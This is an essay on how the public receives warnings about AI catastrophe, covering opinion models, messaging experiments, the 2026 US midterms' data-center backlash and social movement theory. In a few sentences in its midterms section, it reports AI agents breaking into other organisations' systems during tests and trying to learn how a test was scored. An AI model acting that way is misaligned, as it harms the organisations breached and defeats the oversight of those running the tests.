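People who read or hear a warning about AI catastrophe usually become a little more worried, at least for a few minutes afterward. Getting people to see the warning can be harder. ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence, got just over 8,000 views for all the videos on its own YouTube channel in 2025 and early 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). A video it paid an established creator to make got 1.6 million.

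### Receiving a warning and accepting it

John Zaller, in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992), built a theory of public opinion on these two steps. A message changes someone's opinion only if the person receives it, which means noticing and understanding it, and then accepts it:

P(change) = P(reception) × P(acceptance given reception)

People who follow politics closely receive more messages, but they are also more likely to spot and reject those that clash with their values or party. People who pay little attention receive few messages and have little basis for rejecting them.

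Suppose a prominent researcher warns that AI could escape human control. The invented figures below compare a case where the political parties have said nothing about the warning with one where a citizen's own party has dismissed it.

| Citizen | Receives the warning | Accepts it, parties silent | Changes | Accepts it, own party opposed | Changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inattentive | 10% | 80% | 8% | 80% | 8% |
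| Middling | 50% | 80% | 40% | 50% | 25% |
| Highly attentive | 90% | 80% | 72% | 10% | 9% |

If the parties are silent about an expert warning, people who follow politics most closely are the most likely to change their minds, because they are the most likely to hear it. If their party opposes the warning, they will probably hear it and reject it. People who pay little attention don't know what their party thinks, so they would accept the warning as readily as before, but they seldom hear it. People who pay moderate attention are then the most likely to change their minds.

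Heavier coverage would change the pattern. If an accident put the warning on every channel, 60% of inattentive citizens might hear it. If 80% of those who heard it changed their minds, that would be 48% of all inattentive citizens, a far larger share than among attentive citizens whose party opposed the warning.

In Zaller's model, accepting a warning changes a person's opinion only modestly. Zaller thought that most people hold a mixture of considerations for and against, and answer a pollster with whichever come to mind. According to Wikisum's *Zaller*, a set of graduate students' notes on his book, the chance of an answer is that side's share of the considerations. Someone with two reasons to worry about AI and three reasons not to would say she was worried 40% of the time. Accepting one warning would give her a third reason to worry and raise this to 50%. Recent ideas come to mind most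 easily, so researchers who question people straight after a warning probably measure its effect near the peak.

### United and divided elites

An elite cue is a signal from a politician, expert or other prominent figure that people use to form an opinion. When all the cues agree, nobody has a partisan reason to resist them, so public opinion moves in one direction, and the people who pay the most attention shift the most. Zaller's example is the early Vietnam War, when well-informed Americans heard few arguments against the war.

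When elites disagree about an issue, their followers divide too. Suppose Democratic leaders endorse the researcher's warning and Republican leaders dismiss it. Democrats would then respond as in the "parties silent" columns of the table, and Republicans as in the "own party opposed" columns. Among highly attentive citizens, 72% of Democrats and 9% of Republicans would change their minds. Among inattentive citizens, 8% of each party would. If Republican leaders also spread their own message, for example that fear of AI is hype, the parties would move further apart.

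Zaller (2012), in *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out*, found that in a 2008 survey of American voters, the best-informed Democrats and Republicans differed most on issues from the Iraq war to global warming. He acknowledges that well-informed people might have reached these positions by reasoning from different values rather than by following their party. Experiments can separate these explanations. Ma and Miles (2025) randomly varied which party supported an imaginary trade agreement, and support fell when people learned that their own party opposed it or that the other party backed it.

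Zaller also thinks his book gave experts too much credit. He had imagined science-minded specialists developing ideas that politicians then passed on to the public. He now believes that interest groups, political intellectuals and perhaps ambitious politicians do more to start new partisan policies. He also cites Gabriel Lenz's finding that voters adopt their leaders' positions but give those positions little weight when they vote. If that holds for AI, party leaders could change many people's poll answers without changing many votes.

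Cues about AI are not yet clearly partisan. When the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked Americans whether Kamala Harris would have handled various issues better than Donald Trump, AI regulation drew the largest share of "about the same" answers, 24%. But The Washington Times (2026) reports that Democrats and Republicans viewed AI companies about equally favourably in 2024 and that their views had diverged sharply by 2026, with Democrats more negative and Republicans more positive. These views concern companies rather than catastrophic risk, but they could affect whose warnings people accept.

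### How far warnings move people in experiments

In an experiment, every participant gets the warning. Reception is close to 100%, so the results mostly measure acceptance.

The largest experiments come from the University of Zurich. For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) recruited 10,800 online volunteers for three studies between February and June 2024. All lived in the United States except for 1,500 Britons in the second study. Some read five headlines with opening lines about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that the texts would differ in subject but not in style.

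The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and by 0.25 in the third, about 7% and 6% of the scale's range. On a ten-point scale, the third study found a rise of 0.31 points, about half as large in proportion, but this rise was not statistically reliable after the researchers adjusted for the number of hypotheses they were testing. They had registered 69 hypotheses across the three studies, and if none were true, about three would still pass the usual 5% test by chance.

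Tone may affect which opinions change. For an Oxford master's dissertation, Johanna divided 1,200 Americans among a control group and three groups that read a frightening article about AI risk, a hopeful one about efforts to reduce it, or a mixture of the two. The frightening article increased perceived risk and support for a pause the most. It raised the share who called existential risk from AI "extremely high" from 2% to 9%. All three articles increased support for regulation, with no significant difference between them. However, readers found the frightening article less credible. Each tone appeared in only one article, so some other feature of the text may explain the differences. Johanna asks readers to treat the results with caution.

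Arguments for AI risk seem less persuasive when people also see counterarguments. In an AI Impacts survey of about 570 people, short arguments for existential risk raised estimates of that risk by only 1.3% on average, according to PulseAugur's machine-written summary, *AI Impacts survey finds arguments on AI risk sway public opinion slightly*. When counterarguments appeared alongside, more people lowered their estimates than raised them.

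Attendees at the Harvard event in March 2026 changed their views more. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for 13 minutes. The physicist Greg Kestin then challenged him with questions and counterarguments for about 35 minutes before the audience asked questions. The two men report in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* that the mean estimate of existential risk rose from 50.5% to 56.9% among the 89 people who answered both surveys. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but respondents chose among ranges up to 20 points wide, so it could hardly have risen by less.

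Most people didn't change their answer. Of the 35 who did, 29 went up and 6 went down. Newcomers moved most:

| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Went up | Went down |
|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% |

Zaller's model predicts this when everyone receives the message and the best informed are the least ready to accept it. But people who already knew the arguments may have heard nothing new.

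The event can't show how the general public would react. Before Soares spoke, 93% of these respondents already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. About half of the roughly 180 attendees are missing from the comparison. If none of them changed their minds, the average rise for the whole audience was about 3 points. The event also had no control group or later survey, and people who have just listened to a speaker for an hour may feel pressure to agree with him, even in an anonymous poll.

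### Choosing the message and the messenger

Many campaigners have concluded that they should talk about something other than extinction. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for organisations that want to mobilise the public on AI, argue for this in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. In October 2025 they tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans. Respondents repeatedly saw sets of four messages and chose the most and least compelling in each. Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by those about children, and those about existential risk scored lowest.

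People had to choose between messages, so the test could only rank them. Even the lowest-ranked message might persuade many people, and the highest might not persuade anyone who wasn't already worried about jobs. The researchers also didn't check whether anyone later signed a petition. Each theme had only three messages, so a single badly worded one can make a whole theme do badly, as happened with mental health.

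Trippenbach and colleagues hope that pressure over jobs and children will lead to laws, such as mandatory testing and independent audits, that also reduce catastrophic risks. They concede that this pressure might lead only to narrow measures like age limits on chatbots.

A real incident may make catastrophe seem less abstract. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), by the research firm Engagious, reports on focus groups held in July and August 2026, in which conservatives and liberals used dials to react to scripts as they heard them. The first script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, which liberals found fairly convincing and conservatives did not. The second script replaced the three executives with an account of how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and both groups took catastrophic risk more seriously. Most participants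 had never heard of the break-in.

Engagious also changed other parts of the script and reports no control group or number of participants, so this is only weak evidence about the incident's effect. If the incident did have an effect, it was plausibly because people can accept an account of something that happened without having to trust an AI executive. Participants in the first round supported the six proposed policies whether or not they feared a catastrophe, so campaigners may not need to persuade people to fear one to win support for safety rules.

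*Public Perceptions of AI Science and Scientists Relatively More Negative*, which used a national panel from 2023 to 2025, found that Americans viewed AI scientists less favourably than climate scientists or scientists in general, largely because they thought AI research was causing unintended consequences. Someone who views AI scientists less favourably for this reason might still believe one who warns about such consequences.

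The Institute for Family Studies' *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* reports that 60% of voters surveyed agreed with Pope Leo XIV that AI's builders must cultivate moral discernment, and 44% agreed with Senator Josh Hawley that AI works against the working man. These results don't show who persuades best, because the pope's statement is much easier to agree with, whoever makes it. To find that out, researchers would have to attribute the same words to different people at random.

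### Whether talk of extinction crowds out present harms

Some critics argue that warnings of extinction do damage by drawing attention away from harms that AI already causes. *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes a 2023 *Nature* editorial headlined "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that Britain's House of Lords has said exaggerated fears for human survival must not distract policymakers from nearer dangers such as cyberattacks and disinformation. It also reports a complaint from poorer countries that wealthy ones worry about hypothetical future suffering and overlook suffering that is already happening.

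Hoes and Gilardi found one result consistent with the idea that people have a limited capacity to worry about AI, so that reading about extinction makes them less concerned about present harms. In their second study, people who read the extinction headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale than the control group did, but the difference was just short of statistical significance after adjustment (P = 0.051).

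The third study did not reproduce the drop found in the second. The difference was 0.11 points in the opposite direction, which could easily be due to chance. The published P-value of 0.45 implies a 95% confidence interval from about −0.2 to +0.4, so a drop as large as the one in the second study is unlikely. In the first study, the extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause present harms by 0.18 points on a five-point scale.

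Reading about extinction probably doesn't make people care noticeably less about bias or lost jobs, at least in the short run. Institutions could still shift resources away from those problems, because budgets and legislators' time are more limited than people's capacity to worry. If a regulator assigns eight of its ten AI specialists to loss of control, two are left to investigate biased welfare decisions. As *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out, the Zurich experiments leave open what happens to funding and regulatory attention.

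Critics also say that talk of extinction attracts investment by making AI sound powerful. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) offers a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT attracted the money and the resulting speed of development increased the fear. Even if the talk did attract investors, that would not show that anyone neglected present harms as a result. Showing that institutions neglected those harms would require evidence from budgets, news coverage and laws, which surveys of individuals cannot supply.

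### Telling people that experts agree

Climate campaigners often tell the public how many scientists agree that humans are causing climate change, because many people underestimate the number. In 2015 Sander van der Linden and colleagues reported that Americans raised their estimates of this agreement by about 13 points after reading that 97% of climate scientists had reached that conclusion. They called the belief that scientists agree a "gateway belief", meaning that someone who acquires it should become more certain that the problem is real, then more worried, and then more willing to support action.

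Telling people that scientists agree about climate change shifts their estimate of that agreement much more than it shifts their own views. In a test that Bojana Večkalov and colleagues published in 2024, with more than 10,000 people in 27 countries, such a message raised estimates of scientific agreement by about half a standard deviation. It raised belief in climate change and worry about it by a tenth of a standard deviation or less, and had no detectable direct effect on support for public action. People also judge who counts as an expert partly by whether they like the conclusion, as Dan Kahan and colleagues found when they showed Americans the same scientist taking different positions on climate change.

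Campaigners cannot honestly cite a comparable figure for expert consensus on AI, because AI researchers' estimates of the risk of extinction vary so widely. Signatories of the 2023 extinction statement agreed that the risk deserved priority, without saying how large it was. A commenter in the forum discussion *Is there an equally high level of expert consensus* adds that AI risk is hardly a field in the way climate science is. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field found a split between experts who see AI as a tool and those who see it as an agent, which suggests that more data alone may not resolve their disagreement soon.

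Claiming that experts agree would be inaccurate, and also risky, because Yann LeCun or another prominent sceptic could contradict the claim the same day. In a 2014 experiment with 1,000 Americans, Michaël Aklin and Johannes Urpelainen found that even modest scientific dissent reduced support for environmental policy.

Campaigners could make narrower claims that are true, for instance that 58% of the researchers surveyed in 2023 gave at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome. They could also argue that experts don't need to agree for their warnings to be worrying. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) compares the warnings to Boeing's head of safety announcing before take-off that its next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe, and reports that people outside the AI companies increasingly hear them that way. A passenger who heard such an announcement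 would still be worried if Boeing's other engineers put the chance at 1%.

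## How AI became a voting issue in the United States

The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* reports that 56% of voters in the November 2026 midterms told exit pollsters that AI and data centers were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank wary of AI regulation, reports that fewer than 1% of respondents to a New York Times/Siena poll a month earlier called them the most important issue in that vote. The two results are compatible because a voter can call several issues major but only one the most important. Neither result shows whether AI changed who won, or whether voters who considered it were thinking about AI catastrophe or electricity bills.

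### Attention rose more than worry

AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, broke into other organisations' computers several times in 2026. The best-known case is the attack on Hugging Face in July, which began while OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR judged that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests, Anadolu Agency reported. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI paused training of its latest models in September after disclosing that its agents had probed US government websites.

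These events had little visible effect on what Americans thought of AI. In Quinnipiac University's September poll, 53% said AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, about the same as in March. The share telling Reuters/Ipsos that AI was having a negative impact rose from 36% to 39%, but in samples of about 1,300 people, chance alone can produce a change of nearly four points. Some opinions also could not have become much more common, since 91% in the same Quinnipiac poll already thought it important for the country to set guardrails for AI.

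Attention seems to have grown faster. Navigator, a progressive polling project, reportedly found that the share of people naming AI as a priority rose from 7% to 21% in a year. In October 2026, 3% of voters told NBC News that AI data centers were the most important issue facing the country. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) argues that nobody would have given this answer in 2024.

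AI was becoming a voting issue before the break-ins, so they can't have been the cause. *The under-the-radar factor that helped Democrats win* (Goldman, 2025) linked data centers to Democratic victories in Virginia, New Jersey and Georgia in November 2025. Volunteers in Ohio began collecting signatures for a statewide ban in April 2026, three months before the Hugging Face attack. Most participants in Engagious's focus groups in July and August had never heard of the attack.

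### Why the anger settled on data centers

A data center is a building full of computers that store data and run software, including AI models. The largest data centers use enormous amounts of power. One proposal for Upper Sandusky, a small city in Ohio, included a 150-megawatt gas plant that would sell its electricity to a data center next door.

Ohioans told reporters they feared higher electricity bills, noise, pollution, heavy water use and secretive dealings between developers and officials, according to WVXU's *Here’s how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026). People who live near a data center bear most of these burdens, but people everywhere can use the AI it runs, so a town can reject one without losing access to chatbots.

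Residents can also vote on data centers. Ron Theusch, the Minnesota truck driver, felt he could do nothing to control AI, but voters in Piqua, Ohio, banned data centers from their city by two to one. They also removed three city commissioners, one of them the mayor, who had approved a project for Meta, as WOWO's *Ohio voters reject data center projects in all 18 communities* reports.

Piqua's ban was one of at least 41 local measures on data centers in ten states that November. Trackers' totals varied, with one reaching 47, but by nearly every count the industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, a town of fewer than a thousand people. Ohio had 21 of the measures and already had 125 local moratoriums in force (Rogelberg, 2026, *Ohio already has 125 local data center moratoriums*). Many of the votes were lopsided, with restrictions winning 87% in Perry, 80% in Trenton and nearly 77% in Upper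 Sandusky.

The measures ranged from advisory votes to outright bans. One in Kansas imposes a ten-year ban on any data center that uses more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, and only another public vote can lift the ban, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026).

Measures like these usually reach the ballot where people are already angry, so the results overstate opposition in the country as a whole. But polls also show majorities against data centers. Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers* cites an NBC exit poll in which 76% of voters said they would oppose a new one in their community. FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026) reports that Pew found six in ten adults would be uncomfortable with one in their area, and that an Ohio Northern University poll found 55% of Ohio adults opposed.

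Republicans opposed local data centers too, although President Trump had praised the centers and said that communities rejecting them would end up "backwards and poor". According to Zaller's account of elite cues, attentive Republicans should have followed their president. They may instead have been following other Republican leaders, who were giving the opposite cue. Texas governor Greg Abbott, for example, had wanted his state to be the "epicenter of AI development" but then announced that it would stop issuing permits for data centers. People may also need less guidance from politicians about electricity bills than about trade agreements.

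### What voters told the exit polls

The broadcasters' exit polls are less independent of one another than they look. The survey firm SSRS interviewed voters for a group that included the major television networks and the Associated Press, according to The Standard's *Top takeaways from the US midterm elections*. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that AI data centers were a major factor for over half of voters, a figure that probably comes from the same interviews NBC used.

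How important AI appears in polls depends greatly on the form of the question. Cato cites the New York Times/Siena and Gallup polls below, Reason cites NBC's October poll, and Nazzaro and Frazin give the exit-poll figures.

| Poll in 2026 | What respondents judged | Result for AI or data centers |
|---|---|---|
| New York Times/Siena, October | The most important issue in their vote for Congress | Under 1% |
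| NBC News, October | The most important issue facing the country | 3% |
| Gallup | The importance of 11 issues | 10th, ahead of climate change |
| NBC News exit poll, November | How much it mattered to their vote for Congress | Crucial 23%, major 33% |

Roughly nine in ten voters in the exit poll said the cost of living was a major factor, and about as many said the same of government corruption, according to CBS News (2026). If 90% named the cost of living and 56% named AI and data centers, at least 46% of all voters must have named both, which is 82% of those who named AI and data centers. Many of them may have had a single worry, since electricity prices were the main complaint about data centers.

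Questions that make voters choose one top issue can err in the other direction. The Blaze's *Early exit polling shows very unhappy voters* (2026) reports CNN exit-poll results in which 39% of voters chose the economy, 32% democracy, 14% immigration, 8% health care, 4% foreign policy and 3% crime. These add up to 100%, so AI was evidently not among the choices.

People who cared about AI leaned Democratic. According to the Cato Institute, 57% of voters in Texas, 55% in Ohio and 53% in Mississippi called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor, and these voters were more likely than others to back the Democrat. CBS found that most opponents of a local data center voted for Democrats, but that Republicans who opposed one still mostly voted Republican. Hart Research found that Democrats had a 21-point advantage on data centers among voters in battleground areas, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's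 *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026). That result deserves more caution than the broadcasters' figures because its publisher, Climate Power, campaigns against the industry's tax breaks and wants candidates to do the same.

### What the rival political funds bought

Two networks of super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums, fought over AI policy in these elections. Leading the Future favors light regulation and one set of national rules that would override state laws. Its largest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First supports stronger safeguards and gets much of its money from Anthropic. In all, AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South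 Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

The networks' biggest fight was over Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had co-written the state's AI safety law and was running in a Democratic primary for Congress. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent nearly twice as much, about $15 million, for him. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026), in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, nevertheless attribute his loss to Big Tech's money. The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result is little evidence that voters wanted less regulation.

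In the general election, two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million to help Republican senator Darline Graham keep her seat in South Carolina, a state Trump had won by 18 points in 2024. She lost to Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline." Leading the Future put most of its other general-election money into races its candidates would probably have won anyway.

Both networks could claim some successes, though the winners they backed might have won without the money. A Public First committee spent more than $1.6 million helping Representative Valerie Foushee of North Carolina survive a primary challenge, and Leading the Future spent over $300,000 in the primaries on Jared Moskowitz, a Florida Democrat who kept his seat in November. In the closest races, most Republicans backed by either network lost, including those the pro-safety side supported.

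Leading the Future started with about $100 million in August 2025 and finished with just over $20 million. In October 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said AI money in politics was clearly not working. But its failures may have had more to do with a bad year for Republicans than with voters' dislike of AI companies.

### Whether AI decided races

The argument that AI became a voting issue rests mainly on who won. Sherrod Brown won Ohio's Senate seat after calling his opponent, Jon Husted, "the face of data centers". Gina Hinojosa, who promised a moratorium on data centers, beat Governor Abbott in Texas. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) reports that Democrats who took hard-line stances on data centers also won the governorships of Ohio and Georgia, which Republicans had long held. Aidan Yao, an investment strategist,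 told Reuters that the elections looked more like a referendum on AI than on Trump.

Yao's view is hard to reconcile with the exit polls. Trump's approval was 38%, and about four in ten voters said they voted to express opposition to him, according to Boston 25 News' *How key demographic groups voted in the 2026 midterms* (2026). CBS News (2026) reports that most voters told exit pollsters that his tariffs had hurt the economy and that military action against Iran had been a mistake. Several months before the election, Democrats already led by 43% to 37% among registered voters in Pew Research Center's *Midterm voting preferences by race and ethnicity, age, and other demographics* (2026).

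The Democratic lean of voters who cared about AI doesn't show that the issue decided their votes either. Knox (2026) reports in *Exit polls of 2026 voters find Democrats had edge* that, for almost every issue, Democrats led among the voters concerned about it. People who had already decided to vote against Trump's party may have added data centers to their reasons.

Advertising offers a slightly better test of whether the issue won votes. An analyst cited by Reason found that Democrats who featured data centers in their advertisements tended to do worse than other Democrats. Reason suggests that voters could no longer tell the parties apart on the subject, because Republicans had turned against data centers too. Alternatively, Democrats in harder races may have chosen this message because they needed Republican votes. To rule that out, a campaign would have to show the advertisement in randomly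 chosen areas and compare the results.

AI could still have tipped a close race. In Ohio, Brown beat Husted by 4.9 points, 50% to 45.1%. Each voter who switches sides changes the margin by two votes, so about 2.5% of voters would have had to switch to Brown because of data centers to decide the race. That is possible because 55% of Ohio voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor. But anything else that moved as many voters, such as the price of petrol, could also have decided it. AI therefore probably mattered in some places, but it can't explain why Democrats won almost everywhere.

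### How much of this vote concerned catastrophe

Fear of an AI catastrophe seems to have motivated few of the votes against data centers. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, told Nazzaro and Frazin that data centers stand for voters' fears of being replaced by AI, losing their livelihoods and paying more for energy. He also mentioned corruption by technology companies, but not loss of control over AI, even though his group has reason to stress catastrophic risks.

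The exit-poll question doesn't distinguish between these worries. Some outlets describe it as covering "AI and data centers", others "AI data centers" or just data centers. A voter afraid that AI will cause extinction and one angry about a noisy cooling system next door would both have answered "crucial". CBS found that people who expected AI to do more harm than good were more opposed to having a data center nearby, so dislike of AI probably plays some part. But "harm" could mean fake videos or lost jobs, and a person who likes AI can still object to a data center. Angela Huffman, who campaigned against the Upper Sandusky project, says she has nothing against AI itself.

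A few candidates did campaign on AI. Bores and Lasher competed over AI safety in New York, and Manny Rutinel won a House seat in Colorado after making his support for state AI laws central to his campaign. Brad Carson, who helps lead Public First, told Miller and colleagues that AI safety's appeal to voters would be a litmus test for politicians in 2028. His example was Graham's defeat, which he said showed that supporting data centers doesn't help a candidate, though that is evidence about data centers rather than AI safety.

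A local ban would also do little to prevent a catastrophe. A developer can build elsewhere, as Google is doing with a $15 billion expansion in Malaysia, and train the same model there. If developers paid for their own electricity and water, they might win over many opponents without making AI safer. After the election, the industry group Infrastructure for America announced a voluntary pledge to avoid straining local power and water supplies.

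### How long the attention may last

In "Up and Down with Ecology" (1972), the economist Anthony Downs described how American attention to a problem tends to rise and fall. At first only specialists worry about it. Then a dramatic event alarms the public, and people feel confident that a determined effort will solve the problem. Their enthusiasm cools as they learn what a solution would cost and realise that some of them benefit from the problem's cause. They grow discouraged or bored, and another issue replaces it. The problem may return to the news occasionally, and the agencies and programmes governments set up at the height of concern often continue.

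Downs thought attention fades most easily when most people don't suffer from the problem themselves and its cause benefits many people or a powerful few. Both conditions hold for loss of control over AI. Few Americans felt any effect from the attack on Hugging Face, and many expect AI to bring medical breakthroughs. Further break-ins could revive public attention, but that attention would then depend on the kind of incident safety specialists are trying to prevent.

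Opposition to data centers may last longer because electricity bills arrive every month. Downs similarly expected concern about pollution to fade more slowly than concern about most problems, because people could see pollution, it threatened nearly everyone, and they could blame it on a small number of rich companies.

Voters have only begun to face the economic consequences of rejecting data centers. The Ohio Chamber of Commerce's research foundation estimates investment in the state's data centers at $40 billion through 2030, and the industry warns that towns that refuse them will lose jobs and tax revenue. In CBS polling earlier in 2026, more people thought a data center would help local tax revenue than hurt it.

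A vote in Ohio may soon show how much of the opposition to data centers has lasted. Conserve Ohio is petitioning for a statewide vote in 2027 on a constitutional ban on data centers that draw more than 25 megawatts. An organiser estimated in WVXU's *2026 vote will impact potential ballot issue to ban big data centers* (2026) that the group had about 150,000 signatures by mid-November. It needs signatures equal to 10% of the votes cast in the last election for governor, so high turnout in 2026 raised the requirement from 413,387 to more than 459,000, about three times what the group had collected.

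## What a small group of critics needs to win mass support

Most grievances never produce a movement, and those that do usually mobilise only a small share of the people who hold them. By mid-November 2026, Conserve Ohio had about 150,000 signatures for its proposed ban on large data centers, though polling suggests that around five million adults in the state oppose them. Since the 1960s, social scientists have attributed such shortfalls to people's incentives, a lack of money and organisation, unfavourable politics and unconvincing messages. A small group of experts seeking mass support for a warning may face all four problems.

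### Why people leave the work to others

The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that people who want the same thing often won't work to get it. A safety law protects everyone, including those who did nothing to get it passed. So each person does best by letting others campaign, which economists call free riding.

Suppose a law would be worth $1,000 to each of a million people. A day of campaigning costs one of them $100 in lost wages and raises the chance that the law passes by one in 100,000. The campaigner's own expected gain is one cent:

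$1,000 × 1/100,000 = $0.01

The expected gain to all million people combined is $10,000, so the day would be well spent, but nobody who counts only their own gain will spend it. If the law would cost a company $50 million, however, a day of lobbying that lowered the chance of passage by the same amount would be worth $500 to the company, which would gladly pay a lobbyist $100 to do it.

Olson concluded that small groups with a lot at stake tend to out-organise large groups whose members each have a little at stake. He thought large groups could organise only by forcing people to join or by giving members something that outsiders couldn't get, such as insurance or a professional journal.

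Contrary to this argument, many people do join, give money and march, sometimes for the benefit of strangers. They may feel a duty to take part or enjoy the company. Olson conceded that his theory offered little insight into philanthropic and religious groups, which have started some of the best-known campaigns in history.

### Money and organisation

In *Resource Mobilization and Social Movements*, the sociologists McCarthy and Zald (1977) started from Olson's problem and asked who pays for a movement. They assumed that almost any society contains enough discontent to supply a movement with followers. Movements are rarer than discontent because somebody first has to gather money, staff and volunteers.

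Their example is the older Americans who lobbied for Medicare, the public health insurance programme for people over 65. They had needed help with medical bills for years, but a group created by the AFL-CIO organised them only after the legislation had reached Congress and the doctors' association had claimed that older people weren't complaining.

Much of a movement's money can come from what McCarthy and Zald call conscience constituents, people who support a cause but don't stand to gain from it. Rich people have the most money to spare, so an organisation can form around a cause that appeals to them even if the people it would help have none. An organisation funded this way needs few volunteers and can publish reports and employ lobbyists for years without gaining a public following.

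Critics reply that this gives too much credit to sponsors. In the American civil rights movement, black churches, colleges and local associations supplied much of the early money and most of the people. The sociologist Doug McAdam found that outside funding grew mainly after the protests had grown. The Encyclopedia of Religion and Society therefore distinguishes two versions of the theory, one about elite sponsors and one about resources that ordinary people already have.

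### Political openings and elite allies

*Protest and Political Opportunities* (Meyer, 2004) summarises McAdam's political explanation of why the civil rights movement grew when it did. The cotton economy collapsed, many black Americans moved to northern cities, and lynchings became less common. These changes made organising less dangerous and black voters more valuable to politicians. The Supreme Court's 1954 ruling against segregated schools also gave people a reason to think protest might work.

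McAdam later listed four features of politics that affect a movement's chances: how open the political system is, how stable the alliances among elites are, whether the movement has elite allies, and how able and inclined the state is to repress it (quoted in Goodwin and Jasper, *Caught in a Winding, Snarling Vine*, 1999). Sidney Tarrow, a political scientist, argued that people join movements when political opportunities open up, and that their protests then create new opportunities. He thought a group with mild grievances might mobilise when it had an opening, while an angrier group without one stayed quiet. In *Power in Movement* (1998), he added that people also mobilise against threats they can't bear.

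The theory's weakness is that almost anything can count as an opportunity. Goodwin and Jasper point out that if the word covers every condition that lets people act together, every movement has had an opportunity by definition. If it covers only McAdam's four features, the theory leaves many movements unexplained. In a later test, according to Meyer, Jeff Goodwin's team reviewed 100 books about movements and found at least one of the four features in only 59. Some of the books were about artistic movements, to which the theory hardly applies, and the reviewers often disagreed about how to classify a case. But Ruud Koopmans, another sociologist, made a similar complaint in 2005, that the same factor seems to encourage protest in some studies and discourage it in others.

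Meyer suggests distinguishing the chance to mobilise people from the chance to change policy. He found that American campaigners against nuclear weapons won their largest audiences when the government seemed most hostile to them, which was also when they were least likely to change its policy. When a president welcomed them to the White House, they had less reason to protest and the public had less reason to listen. People with good access to government may therefore campaign publicly only after losing it, while people who never had access may first need some sign that the government is open to them.

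### Diagnosis, remedy and call to act

Benford and Snow (2000), in *Framing Processes and Social Movements*, divide a campaign's message into three parts. Campaigners have to say what is wrong and who or what is to blame, propose a remedy, and give people a reason to take part. They can agree on a problem without agreeing on its cause. American peace groups in the 1980s all feared nuclear war, but different groups blamed moral decline, runaway technology, the defence industry, capitalism, or one or both superpowers.

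A message is more likely to win people over if they trust the speaker, can see evidence for it in the world, and recognise it from their own lives. It also helps to be specific. Daniel Cress and David Snow compared 15 organisations of homeless Americans and found that a clear diagnosis and remedy best explained which ones achieved their goals. Groups that pointed to bad conditions in a shelter and asked the people who ran it to fix them achieved more than groups that blamed "the government" for homelessness. Polletta and Chen (2011) similarly conclude that people are more likely to join a cause whose message is clear and coherent.

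Alarm can discourage people from acting. Benford and Snow report that disarmament activists who stressed the severity and urgency of the nuclear threat came to feel less able to do anything about it. The activists kept going by telling one another that they had a duty to try.

Benford (1997), one of the founders of this research, admits in *An Insider's Critique of the Social Movement Framing Perspective* that he and his colleagues tended to pick a successful movement, describe its message and then credit the message with the success. They had hardly studied messages that failed, so they hadn't shown that framing affects how many people join.

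### Movements inside a profession

Scientists who want to change their own field face much the same problems. Frickel and Gross (2005) proposed in *A general theory of scientific/intellectual movements* that a movement among scholars is more likely to begin when high-status people are unhappy with the field's direction. It is more likely to succeed if it has funding, jobs and prestige, places where members can spend time with potential recruits, and ideas phrased to suit the field's concerns. A graduate department can supply most of these, because students work alongside their teachers for years and then need jobs.

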